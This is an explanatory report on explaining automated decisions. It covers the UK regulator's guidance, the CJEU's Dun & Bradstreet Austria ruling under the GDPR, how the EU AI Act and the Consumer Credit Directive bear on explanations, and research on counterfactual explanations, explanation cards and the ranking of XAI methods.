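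The specification could still become binding, because a law or contract can make a document obligatory by referring to it, as ISO/IEC's rules note. For example, the logistics company could require its software supplier to provide a local post hoc explanation for every score and to report its behavioural accuracy, using the definitions in TS 6254.

BSI titled the specification *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*, although the text excludes transparency. It is also not very accessible to the people it might help, because an applicant would have to pay 204 Swiss francs, the ISO/IEC catalogue price, to read it.

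### The UK regulator's six kinds of explanation

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute, offers British organisations more practical advice for free. The ICO is the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, and the Turing is the national institute for data science and AI. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, an independent review of the AI industry in 2017 recommended that the two bodies develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government gave them the task the following year.

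TS 6254 starts from the audience and the method. The British guidance starts from what the affected person might want to know, and ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides this into six kinds of explanation:

- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision, in accessible language.
- *Responsibility*: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- *Data*: which data went into the decision and into the development of the model.
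- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- *Safety and performance*: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- *Impact*: what effects the system may have on the person and on society.

Each kind of explanation has a process-based side, which shows that the organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system, and an outcome-based side, which clarifies one particular decision. If a person made the final decision with help from AI, the organisation should also explain how and why that person reached it. Not everyone needs all six kinds, so the organisation should choose according to the context. The ICO suggests, for example, that impact explanations often work best before a decision, when people can still choose whether to take part.

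The ICO's meaning of "explanation" is much broader than NIST's or ISO/IEC's. It includes justification in the ordinary sense, since the ICO describes the primary aim as justifying a result to the person whose interests it affects. A company could therefore explain the calculation perfectly and still have most of the explanation left to give.

The guidance describes good practice and has never been a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The Act relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The guidance therefore predates the law it is meant to help people follow.

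Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the UK regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code was still in preparation in August, when the law firm Arnold & Porter advised businesses on it in *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It had apparently not appeared by November, because Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) contains an article on what to expect from it. On 30 September, a new body called the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

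In March the ICO had also published draft guidance on automated decisions. It advises organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. This is good advice, although some companies may treat it as permission to say very little. The true reason for the warehouse applicant's rejection can be stated in one non-technical sentence.

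### Six explanations of one rejection

Hiring is a realistic test of the guidance. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Employers often don't realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

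For the warehouse applicant, the six kinds of explanation might contain the following. The last column shows what a security audit of the software could contribute.

| Kind | Process | Outcome | Security audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the company chose this type of model, and how it obtains reasons from it | The software found a year out of work, which lowered the score to 52 | Can show that nobody tampered with the model, but gives no reasons |
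| Responsibility | Who built, bought and runs the software | Whom to ask for a human review, and how long it takes | Can show which account did what |
| Data | Where the training CVs came from, and how the developer checked them | His CV and test results, with the dates as the software read them | Can show whether anyone altered the data, but not whether the software read it correctly |
| Fairness | How the company defined and tested fairness | How the software treated similar applicants | Nothing, unless an attack caused the bias |
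| Safety and performance | How the company measured accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the software was working properly that day | Security, and robustness against attack |
| Impact | Which effects on applicants the company considered | What the rejection means for him, such as a six-month wait before he can reapply | Nothing |

The ICO treats security as one of four parts of one kind of explanation. It defines security as protecting the system from unauthorised changes, keeping it available to authorised users, and keeping private information private, even under attack. An audit could cover this thoroughly. It could also test part of robustness, which for the ICO includes resistance to adversarial attacks. For the other rows, an audit supplies useful background at most.

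The data explanation would help this applicant most. If the company had shown him the dates that the software extracted, he would have spotted the mistake in seconds, without needing to know how the model works. This explanation is also among the easiest to produce, because the software has to store or compute those dates anyway.

Fairness is harder to show than the table suggests. The ICO suggests testing whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. The company could change the name on a CV from David to Diana and get the same score. But a model that penalises years out of work will probably mark down more women than men, because more women take time off to care for children, and changing the name doesn't remove the gap in her work history. The ICO tells developers to look for such hidden proxies. It also lets each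 organisation choose its own formal definition of fairness, as long as it explains the choice, so two companies could give conflicting accounts of the same results and both follow the guidance.

The safety and performance explanation has a different weakness, because it describes groups. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual. If the software is right about 90% of applicants, this applicant can't tell from that figure whether he is in the other 10%. The ICO's example of an accuracy measure is also wrong. It suggests "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". In hiring, precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable for the job, and a false negative is a suitable person whom the software rejects. A company that followed the example could raise precision by shortlisting only the candidates most likely to be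 suitable, but it would then reject more suitable people, making this applicant's problem more common.

### Whether principles without tests can be assured

The ICO encourages organisations to ask whether their explanation tools are "good enough to provide meaningful and accurate information" about a system's logic. An engineer would want to know what counts as good enough. Security assurance depends on claims that could turn out to be false, and it is hard to see what evidence would disprove a claim that explanations are good enough.

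This is a serious objection to all three frameworks, and ISO/IEC's own drafting rules support it. Like OWASP's AI security standard, the rules allow only objectively verifiable requirements, and they prohibit subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also prohibit specifying a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. Under these rules, "explanations shall be meaningful" could not be a requirement in an international standard, and a company that adopts it as a principle can always claim to have met it.

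Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, argue that existing transparency standards are too high-level to specify what explainability requires. Priyadershi (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined four safety publications that apply to self-driving cars, one of which treats explainability as a safety-related property. The publications describe required outcomes without prescribing methods, so Priyadershi had to use judgment to turn them into testable criteria. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes developers, businesses, affected people and regulators as having partly competing interests, so a single pass mark for all of them is unlikely.

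A principle may become testable once someone specifies the audience and the purpose. Phillips and colleagues argue that attention to context makes measurement easier, and present their principles as a roadmap for measurement. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) also includes audience and purpose in its definition of an explanation, which must make something (X) understandable to a target group (G) with respect to a goal (θ). For the hiring software, X could be a rejection, G could be applicants without technical training, and θ could be knowing what to correct or contest.

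The company could then run an experiment with 200 people. It gives everyone a set of CVs with their scores, and gives half of them the explanations as well. It describes a change to each CV, such as another year of management experience, and asks whether the software would now shortlist the person. It then runs the altered CVs through the software and counts the correct predictions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. The company could use it to test a claim such as "Readers of our explanations predict the result correctly at least 80% of the time, and at least 20 percentage points more often than people without them." The explanation in the company's email would probably fail this test, because people who believed it would expect another year of management experience to raise the score, and the software would hardly change it.

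Tests like this can also contradict what designers expect. In a study of house-price models that Phillips and colleagues describe, participants could sometimes predict a less transparent model's output better than a more transparent one's, perhaps because the more transparent model gave them too much information. Satisfaction surveys are weaker evidence, because the applicant might well rate the email as very clear and still fail such a test.

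ISO/IEC's drafting rules support this reply as well as the objection. Under these rules, performance requirements are preferable to design requirements. For example, a standard for a table should specify how stable it must be, not that it must have four wooden legs. "The system shall produce SHAP values" is a design requirement. A requirement about what applicants can do after reading an explanation is closer to a performance requirement, and leaves developers free to find a better method. The scoresheet from Winikoff and colleagues is a step in this direction, because organisations can use it to specify explainability requirements and to assess an existing system against them.

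The objection therefore holds for the frameworks as written, but it doesn't show that explanations can't be tested. Someone still has to choose the 80% threshold and whom to test. A letter that works for graduates may fail for people who struggle with English, and averaging the two groups' results would hide the failure. Such a test can also pass an explanation that gives the wrong cause, as a test of behavioural accuracy can.

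The six British kinds of explanation also vary in how easily an auditor can test them. Responsibility is easy, because the auditor can use the contact details in the rejection email to ask for a human review and see whether a person with the power to change the decision replies. Fairness can be tested once the company has committed to a definition. Impact is the hardest. An auditor can confirm that the company wrote an assessment of how rejections affect applicants, but would struggle to show that anyone considered it when setting the threshold at 60.

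## The right to an explanation after the Austrian credit-score case

The frameworks from NIST, ISO/IEC and the UK regulator are voluntary, so the warehouse applicant could not use them to make the company correct its email. In the European Union, people sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk.

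Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase created a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the argument on 27 February 2025. Its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

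### A good score and a refusal

The operator had relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments. The customer, whom the court calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her about the logic of its assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

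In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not work out from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK then asked another court, the Administrative Court in Vienna, to have the ruling enforced.

More seriously, the Vienna court noticed that the information D&B had given CK showed her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal found that she could not afford €10 a month. Nobody in the case attributed this contradiction to hacking. Like the warehouse company's email, the information D&B gave her was easy to understand but apparently untrue.

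The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what D&B should disclose. The expert recommended giving CK the data that D&B had processed (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to supply at least 25 comparable assessments of other people so that CK could check all this, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the independent opinion that Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) gave the CJEU before it ruled. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

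The duty fell on D&B, even though the operator made the decision, because of an earlier CJEU ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without that ruling, a person asking for an explanation could be told by the scoring company that it only calculates scores, and by its client that it doesn't know how they are calculated.

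### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that CK can require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let her understand which of her data D&B used. D&B must provide it even if the calculation is complex.

The court reached this answer partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch version of the GDPR, relevance in the Romanian and importance in the Spanish, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and easy to understand.

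The court gave more weight to the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them because of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The court reasoned that people cannot fully use these rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. A judge can therefore ask whether CK could write a sensible objection after reading D&B's explanation, which is a practical test that the voluntary frameworks lack.

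"Actually applied" is the most demanding part of the ruling. It corresponds closely to NIST's explanation accuracy, and a justification in ISO/IEC's sense does not meet it if the reason given played no part in the result. If the Vienna court confirms that D&B produced two conflicting results, D&B must explain how it obtained the one that led to the refusal and why the two differ.

But although the CJEU entitled CK to a true explanation, it did not clearly give her a way to check it. Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information be complete enough for her to verify its accuracy, and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The court adopted much of his opinion but left this requirement out of its ruling. It held only that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15. This gap is significant, since the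 case arose partly because D&B's account seemed to be false.

### Why the algorithm is not enough

The expert believed that CK could understand her assessment only if she had the formula. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An invented example shows why. Suppose a company calculates the probability that a customer will pay her bills as follows:

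z = 0.4 + (0.02 × age) − (1.3 × district index) + (0.15 × years at current address)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A woman of 30 has lived for one year at an address in a district with an index of 1.0. Her z is −0.15, which gives a probability of about 46%. The operator accepts only customers above 50%, so it rejects her. The two lines above describe the calculation completely and accurately, and they are far simpler than most modern models. Many people still could not use them, and nobody could without knowing what the district index measures.

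The company could instead tell her that the result would have been 54% if she had lived at her current address for three years rather than one. This is much less information, but it is more useful to her because it shows that the length of her tenancy mattered. If the company has the wrong date, she can send it her lease. D&B's statement about "equal weighting" did not tell CK whether any particular fact had helped or harmed her.

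The CJEU suggested this approach for credit profiles. It held that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says this "could in particular be appropriate". Some commentary makes it sound compulsory. For example, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an analysis on a European consumer law blog, includes the effect of different data among the things a company must explain.

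The suggestion also lets the company choose which difference to mention. In the example, the woman would also have passed if her district's index had been 0.8. A company that would rather not discuss postcodes could tell her only about the tenancy. The scoring company also may not know its client's cut-off. It can then tell her how her score would have changed, but not whether the operator would have accepted her.

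Richard de la Tour went further than the court and concluded that the GDPR does not oblige companies to disclose their algorithms, since people without technical expertise could not understand them. He would have required companies to describe their criteria and the weight of each. His argument assumes that CK would read the formula by herself, but she might take it to a consumer organisation or a statistician, who could enter her data and check whether the result matched the one she was given. The expert was right that somebody needs the formula to check the explanation, even if the person it concerns needs something simpler.

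### Who sees a trade secret

D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal such a secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

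A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The company's interest in secrecy can limit the explanation but cannot justify withholding all information from that person. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the 25 assessments that the expert wanted for comparison.

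The main benefit is that D&B no longer decides whether its own claim to secrecy is valid. An authority with both the formula and the explanation could also check one against the other, which CK cannot do. The Vienna court had asked about such a check, but the CJEU describes the authority's task only as balancing interests. The consumer law blog calls the procedure "a first step" because people still have no direct right to information that a company claims is secret.

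CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a commentary by an international law firm, points out that the court did not settle how much a company must hand over or what safeguards will protect that information. CMS expects that some companies may therefore avoid claiming trade secrecy. Security assurance would help because the GDPR binds an authority's staff to professional secrecy, but that duty will not stop someone from breaking into the authority's files.

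The procedure should rarely be necessary if Richard de la Tour is right that the GDPR does not cover the algorithm itself. A competitor would learn very little from a letter informing CK that her address lowered her score. But some companies treat even general information as secret. According to CMS, on the day of the judgment the campaign group noyb filed a complaint against a Swedish bank that had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain how it calculated a mortgage rate.

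### Who owes an explanation to whom

The GDPR right is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a bank refuses a woman a loan after an employee confirms the model's recommendation, the bank could argue that a person made the decision. She could reply that the employee merely followed the score, as in the SCHUFA case, but she would have to prove it. Two newer EU laws avoid this problem because they also cover decisions in which people take part.

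| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they must explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a scoring company | The person whose data it used | The procedure and principles actually applied | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, in any field |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
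| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, with effects the person considers harmful |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | How to interpret the system's output | High-risk AI systems |

The other provisions partly depend on Article 13, although it gives the applicant no rights of her own. If the company that built the scoring system doesn't tell the bank what the scores mean, the bank will have little to pass on to her.

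Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). However, Article 86(3) limits this right to cases where EU law does not already provide it (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation.

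This is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan but not for all credit. Another law displaces Article 86 only "to the extent" that it provides the same right. The directive protects consumers, so it does not cover a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for work, and it also excludes mortgages. If an employee makes the final decision in these cases, the GDPR may not provide the right either, and Article 86 could then apply. CK's contract was probably not consumer credit under the directive, since she would have paid for the phone service as she used it. Her claim would still depend mainly on the GDPR.

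The directive's right is also newer. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it. Górski argues that courts should read "explanation" broadly enough to include a legal justification. In his example, an applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, but not whether the lender was allowed to count her age against her. She can compare the lender's use of her age with the directive, which requires lenders to base assessments on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

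### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. In a consumer manual, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postpones most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, largely because technical standards were late.

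The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the amendment does not mention it. The client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe reads the amendment the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Article 86 therefore already applies, at least on paper.

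In practice, Article 86 probably applies to almost nothing yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender can therefore argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already part of the Act. That answer is weak because the list's legal effect depends on the classification rules.

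Even if she won that argument, she would face another obstacle in Article 111(2). It exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly from that date. The exemption refers to "this Regulation", so read literally it covers Article 86. A private lender could keep using its 2026 scoring system after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment's preamble presents the exemption mainly as relief for providers, so a court might interpret it more narrowly.

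The delay to Article 13 also supports the view that Article 86 is delayed. Otherwise, banks would owe applicants explanations sixteen months before providers had to give banks the information needed for those explanations. According to CMS, a national court had referred questions about Article 86(1) to the CJEU by March 2025, but that was before the EU changed the timetable. For now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

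None of this weakens CK's right, because the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on access and automated decisions intact. Changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation as part of the same legislative package, and the security company usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining proposals in the first half of 2027. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would not amend Article 15(1)(h), but would affect it in two ways. Companies could more easily justify fully automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made them. They could also refuse access requests that abuse the GDPR for purposes other than data protection. A company might try to use the second change to refuse someone who wants an explanation for a lawsuit. That should fail if courts follow the CJEU, which held that the main purpose of this right is to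 help people contest decisions.

### The American duty to give reasons

US law requires less detail but covers more credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. This duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and the framework that US bank examiners received in November 2026 leaves it unchanged. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Its reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered, which resembles the CJEU's "actually applied". However, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be an adequate reason. In the example above, that would tell the woman which fact to check but not that two more years would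 have been enough. But American applicants learn of their right with the refusal, while CK had to know about the GDPR and ask. The US duty applies only to credit, so it would not help someone whom similar software rejected for a job.

### Why a security finding cannot meet these duties

A security test that found no weakness in D&B's systems could not fulfil any of the duties above, because each requires one party to tell another something about a decision or about how to interpret a system's output. The test report would be equally accurate whether the operator had accepted or refused CK, so it could not explain the refusal.

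EU legislators make the same distinction. The preamble to the 2026 amendment lists vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as separate risks of AI. It also states that a high-risk system that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act where the two overlap. This rule does not cover Article 13 or Article 86. A provider with excellent security evidence would still have to show that banks can interpret its scores.

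Security evidence can help establish whether an explanation is true. D&B has to describe the procedure it actually applied, so it must know which version of the formula it ran and which data it used on the day of the assessment. If employees could alter old records without leaving a trace, neither D&B nor a court could be sure of either. A protected log could also show which of CK's two conflicting ratings the operator received, but D&B would still have to explain to her why that rating was so low.

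## A refused loan and a counterfactual explanation that misleads

The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. That would be a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation can be completely true, and an applicant who acts on it can still be refused a second time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, using an invented loan application.

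A 32-year-old woman earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank's automated system refuses her a loan. The bank explains that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before she reapplies. She works out that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and will have the extra $10,000 by age 34.

### What the applicant takes for granted

The bank has given her only one fact about its model, that it would approve a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. She will be 34 with an income of $55,000, and her plan assumes that these differences won't affect the decision. She probably also assumes that $15,000 would do as well as $14,000, since it would be strange for a bank to refuse someone for saving more. If the bank refuses a friend of similar age, income and balance, she may tell him to save another $10,000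 too.

Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into conditions a bank can check. Let x₀ be her current application, x_C the application in the counterfactual explanation, f(x) the model's score for an application x, and t the cut-off. The bank approves an application x if f(x) ≥ t.

- *Monotonicity* (more savings also suffice): f(x_C + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e is one extra dollar in the account.
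- *Stability of the counterfactual* (the advice survives other changes): every input has a lower limit and an upper limit, with x_C between them, such that f(x) ≥ t for every application x within the limits.
- *Stability around the input* (similar applicants can follow the same advice): there are limits around x₀ such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x within them. The bank refuses all these people now and would approve each of them after the same change.

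The limits form a box around x_C. If it covers ages 31 to 36, incomes from $45,000 to $60,000 and balances from $12,000 to $20,000, her plan will work. But the definition requires only that some box exists, however small, so "stable" means little to her unless she knows the box's size.

### A true statement about a complex model

Suppose that the bank's model makes the following decisions (the numbers are invented).

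| Application | Age | Income | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application today | 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| The counterfactual | 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approve |
| She saves a little more | 32 | $50,000 | $15,000 | Refuse |
| She carries out her plan | 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refuse |
| Her friend follows the same advice | 33 | $48,000 | $13,000 | Refuse |

The bank's explanation is literally true, as the second row shows, but the other rows show why it is useless to her. The model breaks monotonicity at $15,000. It may still be formally stable, but only within a box too small to contain either her plan or her friend's.

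A model can behave like this without anyone intending it. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which may have learned quirks of the training data. If a few past customers with about $15,000 happened to default, the forest may score that range lower than the ranges on either side. Günther and colleagues compare two models that predict people's incomes from Californian census data. In a single decision tree, the counterfactual sits in a large block of inputs that all get the same prediction. In a forest of 20 trees, working more hours than the counterfactual suggests brings back the unfavourable prediction.

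They concede that a bank would probably not choose such an odd model for loans. A bank can also build a model so that extra savings never lower the score, which would fix the $15,000 problem but not the one with birthdays. But the applicant gets the same letter whether the bank's model is sensible or erratic.

### When an explanation carries no information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this point. The applicant starts with the set of all models that, as far as she knows, the bank could be using. Her result rules out every model that would have given her a different score. The counterfactual then rules out every remaining model that would refuse her even with $14,000. It is informative if this second step narrows down how the bank might treat anyone else.

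Let F_predict be the set of models that fit her result, and F_explain the smaller set that also fits the explanation. Draw a random sample S of other applications and compare the patterns of scores that each set could produce for them. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample,

Pr(patterns from F_explain on S ⊊ patterns from F_predict on S) > 0

An explanation is uninformative if it has no chance of excluding a pattern that was possible before, whatever the sample size.

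For ordinary counterfactuals, the probability is zero if the model could be any continuous function or any decision tree of unlimited depth. The proof is that a model this flexible can give a thousand other applicants any pattern of scores and still approve the single application in the bank's letter. It needs only a bump at that point, too narrow to affect the others. So the letter doesn't rule out any scores the woman previously thought possible for those people. More letters don't help, because the model can have a bump for each. This is a problem for a regulator who hopes to work out how a model behaves from refusal letters.

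The same result holds for SHAP when the model could be a tree of unlimited depth, but it changes if the depth has a known limit. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row can sort people into at most eight groups, so it soon runs out of groups that could form a bump. The limit only helps an applicant who knows it, so it isn't enough that every tree a bank can run has a finite depth.

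A bank could also make a counterfactual informative by guaranteeing that it is the closest application with a different result. The woman would then know that every application closer to her own would also fail. In practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals find a nearby application but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

Another solution is to limit how fast the score can change. Suppose the score at $14,000 is 0.54, the cut-off is 0.50, and the bank guarantees that a $1,000 change in her balance never moves the score by more than 0.01. With her age and income unchanged, any balance from $10,000 to $18,000 would then be enough. She would also learn that the bank had asked her to save at least $4,000 more than she needed.

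"Uninformative" is a slightly misleading word here. If the woman received $10,000 tomorrow, the bank's letter would be exactly what she needed. The definition ignores that case because a random sample has no chance of containing that exact application. It also counts only what she can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. An applicant's guess that the bank's model is fairly smooth may well be correct, but it would rest on what she believes about banks, and the letter gives her no more reason to think the model is smooth.

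### Explanation cards

The bank can examine its own model, so the 2026 paper proposes that it supply the missing information. An explanation card contains the explanation, the range within which it holds, and a warning about conclusions that don't follow from it. The example uses German credit data, with savings in Deutschmarks (DM), the currency before the euro. A program called DiCE searched for the counterfactual, and the finished card contains the following points:

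- The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. They should open a savings account and save 100 DM.
- This advice holds as long as they have more than 100 DM in savings and don't open a checking account. Their housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Other changes, such as a new job or another dependant, may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

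The warning about the checking account is valuable because someone who goes to a bank to open one account might easily open the other on the same visit. But the card mentions age only in connection with similar applicants, so a 25-year-old who needs two years to save cannot tell whether the advice will still hold at 27. This may be because Günther and colleagues restricted part of their analysis to features that a person might change. A savings plan still has to account for the applicant getting older, even though that isn't a choice.

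The card is also easier to produce here because the classifier is a single decision tree, so the conditions can come straight from the branch that ends in approval. Applicants who meet those conditions are certain to be approved. Others may or may not be, since a change such as opening a checking account might lead to another branch that ends in approval. If the tree is small, the bank could publish it instead. Cards would be most useful for random forests and neural networks, where the bank has to find the range by other means and may discover that it is tiny. An accurate card for the woman in the example might state that the advice holds only until her next birthday and only for balances between $13,500 and $14,500, so she would at least know not to spend two years following it.

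A second card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The example patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22, so age lowers the predicted risk. In a plot of many patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age and reaches about zero at 53. The plot doesn't show that this patient would get a higher score at 53, though the doctor may conclude that it does. The score is the sum of all the SHAP values, and changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs. If ten more years raise the SHAP value for age by 0.2 but lower the one for a symptom by 0.3, the score falls by 0.1.

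Günther and colleagues found such a case. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but the model's prediction for the patient fell when the researchers increased only that patient's age. They suspect that age interacts with chest pain during exercise, whose SHAP value varied between 0.3 and 0.5 among patients who had it.

The card's software varies the age of each of the 50 neighbours and records how the prediction changes. It then draws dotted lines at the highest and lowest results. One card covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and cholesterol of 157 to 325. The doctor should use the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age only if the dotted lines are close together. The lines are based only on the 50 patients tested, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside them.

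The mathematical guarantee behind the SHAP card can be very weak. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and this patient's score is 0.25. The explanation counts as informative even if the SHAP values of similar patients vary by a total of 0.74, which would allow scores anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Günther and colleagues state that informativeness is a minimum requirement and does not make an explanation useful.

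Each explanation method and each use needs its own card, and nobody has yet tested these cards with users. Retraining the model can also make a card out of date while a woman is halfway through a two-year savings plan.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A lender might hope to avoid these problems by choosing a better explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, selected from more than 100 in 30 survey papers. It scores each method from 1 to 5 on aspects of faithfulness (NIST's explanation accuracy), robustness and complexity. ChatGPT proposed the first scores, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature.

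A legal expert on the team worked out which of these properties each part of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For Article 86, which concerns explanations to affected persons, the explanation must include the inputs that mattered, leave out those that didn't, be stable and be short. Resistance to manipulation is partly required. DiCE's score works out like this:

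faithfulness = (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, or 0.80 after division by 5

robustness = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 2, or 0.40

simplicity = 4, or 0.80

overall = (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.67

The same formula gives these results for SHAP and for Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a short if-then rule:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
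| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP also comes first for the information that providers owe deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

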